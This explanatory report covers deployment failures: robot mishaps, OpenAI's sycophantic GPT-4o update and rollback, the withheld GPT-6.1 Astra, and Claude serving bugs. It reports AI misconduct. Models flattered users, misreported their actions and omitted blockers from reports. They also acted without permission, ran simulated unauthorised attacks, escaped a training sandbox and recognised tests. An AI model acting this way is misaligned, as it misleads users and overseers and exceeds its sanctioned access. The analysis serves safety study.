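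Customers of the previous robot barista had tended to leave without answering any questions, so the team moved the questions to the tablet and asked them during brewing. This got more answers, but the text was too small for some residents and others had never used a touchscreen, so bistro staff stepped in to help. The robot was meant partly to give staff more time for conversation, but it took up more of their time, some of which they spent with residents.

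Wilson and colleagues now recommend that someone independent verify the instructions before a robot starts serving the public. The easiest way is to give the instruction sheet to an employee who has never seen the robot and watch without helping. Engineers who start a robot every day are unlikely to notice a missing step because they perform it from habit.

### Turning mishaps into a checklist

Robot researchers repeat such mistakes partly because journals offer little reward for describing them. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) wrote *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* to record what experienced teams know. Drawing on a combined 42 years of deployment experience, they first listed the steps they had taken, or wished they had taken, in their own projects. They then merged the lists and sorted the items by phase (before, during and after deployment) and by whether they concern the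 robot, the people or the public site. The resulting table has 48 topics, each on a card with detailed items on the back.

They then showed the cards to six other researchers in hour-long interviews. Most of the resulting changes were additions. One interviewee objected to the order of the cards. The authors tended to choose a robot before a site, but this researcher always visited the site first. In response, the authors dropped the fixed order within each phase.

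Much of the checklist covers mundane tasks, which makes it useful. Before opening, a team should visit the site at the time of day when the robot will run, try the Wi-Fi in several spots, find the power sockets and look for floors that the robot cannot cross. It should test the robot in the laboratory and again on site, get permission from whoever runs the building, train the attendants, plan how to protect recordings of passers-by and keep the emergency exits clear. While the robot is running, the team needs to know who is on site and what that person does when an error occurs. Someone has to maintain the robot, check that the cameras are recording, answer the public's questions and stay in touch with cleaners and security guards. Afterwards, the team has to remove the equipment, store the data and send the hosts a report.

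The host organisation can withdraw its permission, a risk that is easy to underrate and that no software test would reveal. *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to put a multilingual robot in a university's student services centre in January 2024. Shortly before the start, the centre changed managers and the new management cancelled the project. The researchers spent several months rebuilding the relationship, partly by showing staff videos of the robot and every dialogue it might have, and ran their study just before the next academic year.

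Sydney Thompson, who co-wrote the checklist, used it in 2025 for a robot in a university rotunda. It prompted Thompson to write two guides for the attendants, one on starting the robot and one on handling problems, and the attendants used them to fix simple problems on their own. But the rotunda was busier than expected, the robot moved more than in testing, and after several hours a motor overheated. The robot had to cool down before anyone could restart it. Heat builds up over hours, so a short rehearsal is unlikely to reveal the problem, as the Nao's attendants had found in 2019.

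The checklist would probably have helped at both the help desk and the bistro. Asking who is present would have revealed the gap left by the meeting, and testing the start-up guide would have revealed the missing step. The checklist would not have caught the gesture bug. Liang and colleagues show that experienced researchers find the list useful, but they have not compared deployments with and without it, so whether it reduces failures is unknown.

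### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A large dancing robot is harder to deal with than a small one on a table, as staff at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, found in early 2026 when their humanoid robot knocked plates and chopsticks off a table while performing for customers. Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, cites a local newspaper's report that someone had accidentally switched the robot to a more vigorous dance. The company denied any malfunction. In a statement reproduced in Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, it said staff had brought the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request. Both explanations could be true, and in either case the robot was performing a programmed routine without the space it needed, which breached its operating domain.

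Three employees struggled to hold the robot while one of them looked at her phone, apparently for the controls in its app, according to Jacobs in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*. Fox Business reports that the struggle lasted about another minute. The staff contained the robot by hand, but the reports do not establish whether a command from the app ended the dance or the routine finished on its own. Nobody was hurt. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reports that the robot later went back to work with a slower dance, so the lasting remedy was to restrict what it could do.

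A minute is a long time to search for a stop control, and the usual answer is a red button on the machine. What should happen after someone presses it is less obvious. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop:

- In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to its motors at once. Whatever is moving coasts to a halt or meets a brake.
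- In a category 1 stop, the controller first brings the motion to a halt under power and then cuts the power.
- In a category 2 stop, the controller halts the motion and leaves the power on.

Only the first two categories may serve as an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power might move again. For most machines, either is safe. A wheeled robot such as Pepper can stand without help from its motors, and a driverless taxi without power stays upright, though it may disrupt the traffic behind it. A robot on two legs stays up only because its motors correct its balance many times a second. A category 0 stop ends those corrections along with the unwanted movement, so the robot can fall.

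A simple model gives an idea of the danger. Treat the robot as a rigid, uniform pole of length *L* that pivots at the feet. As it falls, its potential energy *mgL*/2 turns into rotational energy (*mL*²/6)ω², where *m* is its mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is its rate of rotation. The top therefore hits the floor at a speed of

ω*L* = √(3*gL*).

For a robot 1.7 metres tall, this speed is about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds, which leaves a bystander little time to react. A real robot's knees and hips may fold when the motors lose power, so that it crumples instead of toppling, but its full weight still comes down near its feet. Anyone who has just pressed a button on its back is close enough to be hit. In Cupertino, three people had their hands on the robot in a restaurant where customers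 cook in hot broth at the table.

A category 1 stop can avoid this problem. The robot stops its arms, keeps its balance, lowers itself to a crouch or to its knees, and only then cuts the power. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility Robotics' newest humanoid already drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner, without anyone pressing a button. A kneeling robot has less distance to fall if it then loses power.

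The controlled stop takes longer, though, and it depends on the parts that may have failed. If the fault is in the balance software, a leg motor or the battery, the robot may be unable to kneel. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power if the robot has not settled within a few seconds, but then it falls anyway. No stop category makes it safe to stand next to a faulty humanoid, so people also need to keep their distance. The fall model suggests that everyone except a trained attendant should stay farther from the robot than it is tall, and farther still if it is walking or dancing. That would rule out performances right next to diners.

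*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, including how to handle hardware failures and falls, and fewer addressed standards. The International Organization for Standardization has since taken up the balance problem in a project, ISO 25785-1, which proposes separate safety requirements for mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, whether they move on legs or wheels. It covers industrial robots, whose operators can train the people nearby and mark off the floor, but a restaurant can't do either with its customers.

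## ChatGPT's flattering update and its rollback, April 2025

Any diner at the Cupertino restaurant could see that the dancing robot had malfunctioned. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was harder to recognize as a fault because many users enjoyed it. OpenAI used people's approval both to train the update and to decide whether to release it, so the same bias affected both steps.

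### Several improvements that added up to a fault

OpenAI often updates the model behind ChatGPT without changing the model's name. Between May 2024 and April 2025, it released five major updates to GPT-4o, all aimed at the model's personality and helpfulness. According to OpenAI's postmortem, engineers make each update by further training a base model in two steps. They first train it on good responses written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

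The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In the simplest arrangement, the total reward for a response is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where each *r* is one signal's rating and each *w* is that signal's weight. OpenAI does not publish its formula or weights, but the sum shows how a new signal can weaken an old one that nobody has touched. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and all the others together also have 1, the main signal supplies half of the total weight. Adding another signal with a weight of 0.5 cuts that share to 40%.

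The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of the user and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that training favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 30 points, and three changes reduce that lead by 15, 10 and 10 points. The candid answer still leads by at least 5 points after any one or two of the changes, but after all three, the flattering answer leads by 5. Engineers who measured only the intended benefits would judge each change a success and miss the shrinking lead, which they would have seen if they had also measured flattery.

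This account is OpenAI's early assessment and does not specify how much each change contributed to the problem. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. The case against the thumbs signal is stronger, because OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is more ambiguous. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a steady job can rate the answer immediately but may not learn for months whether the advice was good. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, accordingly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

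In a blog post about OpenAI's postmortem, the software developer Simon Willison expressed surprise that the company appeared to be using the buttons in this way for the first time, after collecting the data for a couple of years. It may not have been the first time, because OpenAI's earlier statement described thumbs data as a regular part of teaching the models, and the company called the new signal an additional one in its postmortem.

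### What the checks measured

OpenAI tested the combined update as well as its parts, but none of the tests measured flattery, so the fault reached users.

The offline evaluations were meant to estimate how useful people would find the model. They covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. But a flattering answer can still contain correct facts and working code, and it may even seem more helpful to a judge who sees only one answer.

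OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. They could miss a chatbot encouraging an ordinary person's anger, because that person is not malicious and may never raise a high-stakes topic. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

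Hands-on testing came closest to finding the fault. Before each launch, people who know the Model Spec well spend a lot of time talking to the new version, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while.

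Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred in side-by-side comparisons, and how much they used the service. These users seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI then had to choose between favourable numbers and an unease the testers could not quantify. It went with the numbers and later called this the wrong decision. The choice was less foolish than it looks in hindsight, because experienced testers may also feel uneasy about harmless changes, and OpenAI had only a handful of earlier updates from which to judge how often their unease is justified. But it could have held the update for a few days first, asked the testers to describe what felt wrong, and looked for that in the A/B test's conversations.

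OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery and undue agreement. The company had also discussed the risk and was researching related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot, but it had not made that research part of the release process or built a sycophancy test that could stop a launch.

A basic test for flattery can be inexpensive. Engineers could write 100 seriously flawed business plans, present each to the old and new versions as the user's own idea, and count how often each version praises the plan. If the old version praised 10% of them and the new one 30%, the gap would be more than three and a half times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. This test would miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation, but it would probably have identified flattery as the source of the testers' unease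 and measured how much it had increased.

### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

OpenAI's A/B test was small, so a bigger one may seem the obvious remedy. More users reduce random error, but the error in this test was systematic. The measured difference in approval between the two versions has three parts:

measured difference = Δ + β + ε.

Here Δ is the change in how well the answers serve people, β is the extra approval that flattery earns, and ε is random error. With *n* ratings of each version, the typical size of ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but β does not shrink.

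Suppose that the new version serves people slightly worse, which lowers the share of thumbs-up ratings by 1 percentage point, while its flattery raises that share by 3 points. The share then rises from 80% to 82%. With 1,000 ratings of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, and the flattering version has roughly a 13% chance of scoring lower by chance. With 100,000 ratings of each, the standard error falls to about 0.18 points, so the flattering version will almost certainly score higher, and managers will be more confident in the wrong choice.

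Using thumbs-up ratings in both the training reward and the A/B test score made the problem worse. A model trained towards answers that get thumbs-up ratings will tend to score better on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

Other measures could have exposed the problem with the same small group. Reviewers could have read a sample of the conversations, or OpenAI could have asked users a week later whether they still thought the advice was good. Analysts could also have separated requests for personal advice from requests for computer code, where a user soon finds out if an answer is wrong. Flattery was common enough that a small sample was unlikely to miss it by chance, so the earlier formula for how many uses it takes to see a rare failure is of little use here.

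### The weekend after the release

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They edited the system prompt late that night. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the original update for roughly three days and a milder version for about another day.

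User feedback helped get the update approved and later helped expose its fault. OpenAI does not explain which comments persuaded it. The feedback plausibly changed because people in an A/B test rate one answer at a time and can welcome a single compliment, while someone praised for every idea all weekend may notice a pattern. After a full release, such people can also compare their experiences in public.

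The prompt edit worked quickly because it changed only the text sent to the model. But it did not undo the training that had made GPT-4o flattering, so the instruction to be more candid had to counteract that training. OpenAI credits the edit with reducing much, but not all, of the harm.

The rollback removed the model's trained tendency to flatter, but it required OpenAI to replace the model across a very large service. In general, servers must load the older model before they can answer with it, and if too many do so at once, the rest may not be able to handle the traffic. Engineers therefore move users across gradually and watch for errors. OpenAI said the rollback took about a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Rolling back suited this case because the fault lay in the trained model. A fault in the software that runs a model can arise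 without retraining and remain after the older model is restored.

OpenAI withdrew the whole update because it could not quickly separate the good changes from the bad, so users also lost any improvements from the changes to memory and data. The rollback could not undo the answers people had already received. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI. Nobody has published a figure for how many made a bad decision because of a flattering answer, but one in 10,000 would be 50,000 people.

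A slower staged rollout would have reached fewer people. If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of users over the weekend, at most about 25 million people would have received it, which is still more than enough to produce complaints.

### A failed release process or a quick recovery

One can read the episode as a fairly successful recovery. OpenAI recognised the fault within about three days of starting the release, reduced it the same night, and restored the old version by about the fifth day. Only a week after the release was complete, it published an unusually detailed account of its mistakes. Willison had found the first statement thin but compared the fuller account to "a good outage postmortem", the kind of report engineers write after a service goes down. If no set of tests can catch everything, the ability to undo a bad release within days is valuable protection.

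On the less favourable reading, OpenAI's mistakes began before the launch. Testers had noticed something wrong, the company's own rules discouraged the behaviour, and staff knew about the risk. Willison thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the testers' concerns. The company also released the update to everyone within two days, so hundreds of millions of people could already encounter the fault by the time the company had its first real evidence of it.

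The second reading fits the evidence better. The fast rollback limited the damage, but it depended on a fault so obvious that the public noticed it over a weekend. A milder update that made people slightly more reliant on the chatbot over several months could have passed the same checks without causing enough complaints to prompt a rollback. By then OpenAI might have built several further updates on top of it, making it much harder to return to the earlier version.

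### OpenAI's promises and the return of GPT-4o

In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes offer new versions first to volunteers who want to give feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to seem fairly subtle.

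There is some evidence that OpenAI began to measure flattery. In August 2025, it reported that GPT-5, its next major model, was substantially less sycophantic than earlier models. It made the claim alongside the results of a joint exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran their safety tests on each other's models. The exercise covered models released before GPT-5, so it did not independently check the claim.

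A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a newer model, included tests of whether the model deceives users and how it responds to simulated people with mental health problems. The simulated conversations address the personal use of ChatGPT that the company admitted it had not given enough attention in 2025. Sycophancy does not appear in any heading of the card's alignment chapter, though it may have been tested under another heading.

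User approval became an issue again on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, often because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI made the model available again to paying subscribers. According to the design company ZURB, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things" at the launch.

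User complaints helped to remove a version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and in August they brought the model back. The August complaints don't necessarily mean that users wanted the flattery back, since OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update. Some may have had good reasons to prefer a familiar model; a writer, for example, might have spent months learning how to get useful edits from it. Others may have valued it because it agreed with them. The protests don't measure how many users belonged to each group, because the people who protest are the ones who care most.

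OpenAI could easily reverse its August decision because it could still run the old model. If it had offered GPT-5 alongside GPT-4o, it could have seen who switched back and asked them why before removing anything. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then subscribers had had six months to get used to its successors.

### The model that OpenAI held back

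The promise to block a launch over bad behaviour had its clearest test in September 2026. OpenAI's Astra models are agents that can carry out long tasks with software and online accounts as well as answer questions. The company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got it first so they could fix security weaknesses the model might help attackers exploit. The rollout was much more cautious than the two-day release of April 2025, but it annoyed many of the paying subscribers who had to wait. According to ZURB, Altman apologised for a "messy rollout".

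The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on 28 September the company decided not to release it, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of two problems. The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

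The decision resembled the one in April 2025 because the faults again came with something users would like. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and keeping it persistent. A user who sees only the finished job may rate a persistent agent highly, unaware that it used an account without permission. An A/B test based on user approval could therefore have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra for much the same reason that an earlier test favoured the flattering GPT-4o.

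This time OpenAI put the tests of behaviour first, as it had promised. The case was easier than the one in 2025, though, because the company could name the faults and had tests that revealed them, while in 2025 it had only a vague unease among testers. It was also under pressure. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) lists several recent incidents in which agents built on OpenAI's models had improperly accessed other organisations' websites, including an Australian government health portal. Whether the company would cancel a launch because experienced testers disliked a model's tone is still unknown.

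Withholding a new version leaves people with the previous one, which may have faults of its own. On the day of the cancellation, the British government's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model already in service. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had found in its own safety overview that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be correct, because an overall figure can hide a bad result in one category, as the average did for the bank's receptionist.

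Outside scientists mostly welcomed the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity researcher Andrea Baronchelli found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight so that such decisions do not rely only on a company's goodwill. He also warned against just training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem, and asked for evidence that any improvement extends beyond those tests.

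Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings created a similar overlap between training and testing in 2025. Testing on a separate set of cases that the trainers never see gives a better idea of whether a repair has worked.

Withholding a model from release also does not prevent accidents during its development. Mint describes an internal research model (not GPT-6.1 Astra) that was supposed to have no internet access but found a way to reach a public chatbot during training on 20 September. Monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. The delay shows that a fast alarm is of limited use if the people who receive it cannot stop the system quickly.

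OpenAI has since moved some of its checks to earlier stages. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring engineers to document their safety arguments before they continue a frontier training run. The company admits that these arguments are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and that its stricter requirements slow down releases.

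The delay was modest. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was 50 days after news of the cancellation and two to seven weeks later than an October launch. Customers could evidently still buy the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares it with GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two new models, and lists the two Sol models at the same prices.

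GPT-6.2 Astra still had a fault of the kind that stopped its predecessor. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent asked to combine ten files might not mention in its summary that one was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception", and the company reports that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions.

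Publishing this weakness at launch was consistent with the promise to explain known limitations, and it gives customers a reason to check an agent's reports against its work. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the omissions could be more common in live use than in the published test results.

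## Faults in serving Claude, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous model. Anthropic could not fix Claude that way when users began to report worse answers in August 2025, because the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, had not changed. The faults were in the software and hardware that run the model, called the serving or inference system.

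When a user sends a message, a load balancer (a program that spreads work across servers) assigns it to a server. The server's chips use the model's weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A sampling program picks one token, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A mistake in any of these steps can spoil the answer without causing an error message. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that serve language models, classes such failures as silent and crashes as loud. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a survey of 929 bugs in five programs for running language models. More than 35% of the bugs led to wrong output, a hang or another symptom short of a crash.

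Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September. The company offers Claude through its own API (the interface other programs use to send requests) and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs the model on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each type of chip needs its own optimisations, so a change that works on one can fail on another.

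### Requests sent to the wrong servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer Claude Sonnet 4 with a window of one million tokens and had configured some servers for it. From 5 August, some ordinary short requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. Anthropic has not explained why the answers were worse.

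At first the routing mistake affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine load-balancing change that accidentally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The share was much lower on the two cloud services, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and at less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

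Anthropic's routing is also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tend to go to the server that answered the earlier one. Suppose 1,000 users each send 45 requests, and 0.8% of all requests, or 360, go to the wrong server and get a bad answer. If the load balancer chose a server independently for every request, the detection formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ would give each user a 1 − 0.992⁴⁵, or about 30%, chance of at least one bad answer. If it keeps each user's requests on the same server, the fault reaches fewer users but gives each of them more bad answers.

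| When the load balancer picks a server | Users affected, out of 1,000 | Bad answers per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| For every request | 303 | 1.2 |
| For every conversation of nine requests | 39 | 9 |
| Once for all 45 requests | 8 | 45 |

Anthropic also reports that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence, because Anthropic's figure describes real users, who sent different numbers of requests while the share of misrouted requests rose from 0.8% to 16%. At 16%, even a user who sent only two independent requests would have a 29% chance of having at least one misrouted.

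Sticky routing makes complaints contradictory, because one developer may get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague sees nothing wrong. It also weakens tests. If one server handles every message in a conversation, a tester who sends 45 messages in that conversation has a 0.8% chance of finding the fault, because they count as a single trial. The tester would need to start 45 separate conversations to get the 30% chance.

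Anthropic deployed corrected routing rules on 4 September. It finished rolling them out to its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and to Bedrock by 18 September.

### Stray characters in English answers

On 25 August engineers deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A few people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

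The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled back the change. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an Anthropic notice that covers the first part of this period. According to the notice, an update to the serving software degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, and Anthropic had rolled the update back for Opus 4.1 and was doing the same for Opus 4. The matching dates suggest that the notice describes the same fault. If so, the fault remained in Sonnet 4 for about five days after engineers had found it in Opus 4.1. Rolling back every model that had received the update would have been safer, but it would also have undone some harmless changes.

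Stray characters are easy to test for, because a program can flag characters from a writing system that doesn't belong in the answer. Anthropic has since added such tests to its deployment process.

### A workaround that hid a second bug

The most complicated of the three faults could exclude the most likely next token. Claude picks tokens partly at random, and drawing from every possible token would sometimes produce nonsense. Anthropic therefore uses top-p sampling, in which the software takes the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws only from those.

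The software used a top-*k* operation to find the *k* most likely tokens. Claude is too large for a single chip, so the probabilities are spread across many chips, and sorting them exactly takes time. Anthropic used an approximate top-*k* because it was much faster. The approximation may get the least likely tokens wrong, which should hardly affect quality.

Losing the most likely token is far more serious. If "Paris" has a 95% chance of coming next and the software drops it, the software must choose among the tokens that shared the other 5%, and each becomes 20 times as likely.

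The fault began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude calculates its probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU's processor works natively with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. By default, the compiler that translates engineers' code into chip instructions therefore converts some operations to 32 bits to make them run faster. As a result, two steps of the same calculation could hold slightly different values for the same probability.

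A simplified example shows how rounding can remove the most likely token. Suppose its probability is 0.4012, which bf16 rounds to 0.4004. One step works in 32 bits and records the highest probability as 0.4012. The next step works in 16 bits and keeps only tokens with at least that probability. The most likely token now has 0.4004, so this step drops it.

In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software that serves Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and at zero the software should always pick the most likely one. The engineers added a workaround for that case.

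By 11 August 2025 Anthropic's engineers had traced the problem to the mismatch in precision, and on 26 August they deployed new sampling code that fixed it. They removed the workaround, which now seemed unnecessary, but it had also been hiding a bug in the approximate top-*k* operation. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip processes together), the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the most likely token could again be dropped.

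This bug was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result depended on which unrelated operations ran before or after, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic first saw the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code for that model too as a precaution. As a lasting fix, it switched to exact top-*k*, which had become faster, and standardised some other operations on 32-bit precision.

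InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, the small automatic checks for individual pieces of code. The test that Anthropic published for the compiler bug only prints its results, so someone has to read them to notice a failure. The criticism seems fair. Because both faults had the same symptom, the engineers could have written one check that the most likely token always survives, and kept running it after they removed the workaround. The check might still have missed such an erratic bug, but running it on TPUs with many batch sizes would have given it a reasonable chance of catching it.

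### Why diagnosis took a month

Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, then deploys it to a small canary group. None of this revealed the faults. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late that month.

Benchmark averages are too noisy to show a fault that affects so few requests. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions, the standard error is about 1.8 points. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong server and the model got all of them wrong, the score would fall by only about 0.6 points. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a bad token in the middle of an answer may not change the final mark.

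Error codes and response times in a canary group would not have shown that answers were garbled. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine and did not alter the model.

An outage in June 2026 shows how much faster engineers respond when a failure produces obvious errors. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models began returning errors at 17:23 UTC on 16 June. The company posted a notice six minutes later and ended the outage in about two hours. In the worst hour of August 2025, a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests had gone to the wrong servers, but Anthropic took four more days to deploy a fix.

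Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the answers people were complaining about. Loosening such rules can deter customers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that a later model stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days for safety checks, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the model for that reason.

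The overlap between the faults may have been the greatest difficulty. Each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so together they looked like random variation. Overlap can also make a correct repair look like a failure, because people affected by the remaining faults keep complaining.

Operators can just as easily declare such a case closed too early. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its public status page, listed two of the faults as resolved. Three days later the company added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by one of them. It had given 4 September as the end of the routing fault, but the fix did not reach all of its own platform until 16 September.

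*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 53% of verifiable public incidents with AI systems as silent, and unnoticed failures could push the true share higher. It recommends that operators monitor the answers themselves, for example their length, similarity to earlier answers and quality on specific tasks.

Software can also speed up the search for a cause once someone has noticed a symptom. *Ekka* (2026) describes a tool that correctly diagnosed 17 silent errors in two widely used programs for serving language models, for about $30 per error. It also diagnosed four new errors, which the programs' developers confirmed.

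In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic promised to use evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, and build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers, because their examples had helped isolate the faults.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The next group of faults arose in Claude Code, which runs on top of the serving system and lets Claude read a software project, edit files and run commands. This kind of software, called a harness, also controls what the model receives with each request, including the system prompt, settings and session history. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote on the forum Hacker News that a harness fault introduced on 26 January 2026 lasted two days before the team rolled it back.

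The faults that began in March took longer to resolve. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces them to three separate changes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, the setting for how thorough the model should be, from high to medium. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the setting is sent with the request and doesn't change the model's weights, but can change the answer a great deal. In one example, high effort produced about seven times as many tokens as a lower setting. Some users had been waiting so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks.

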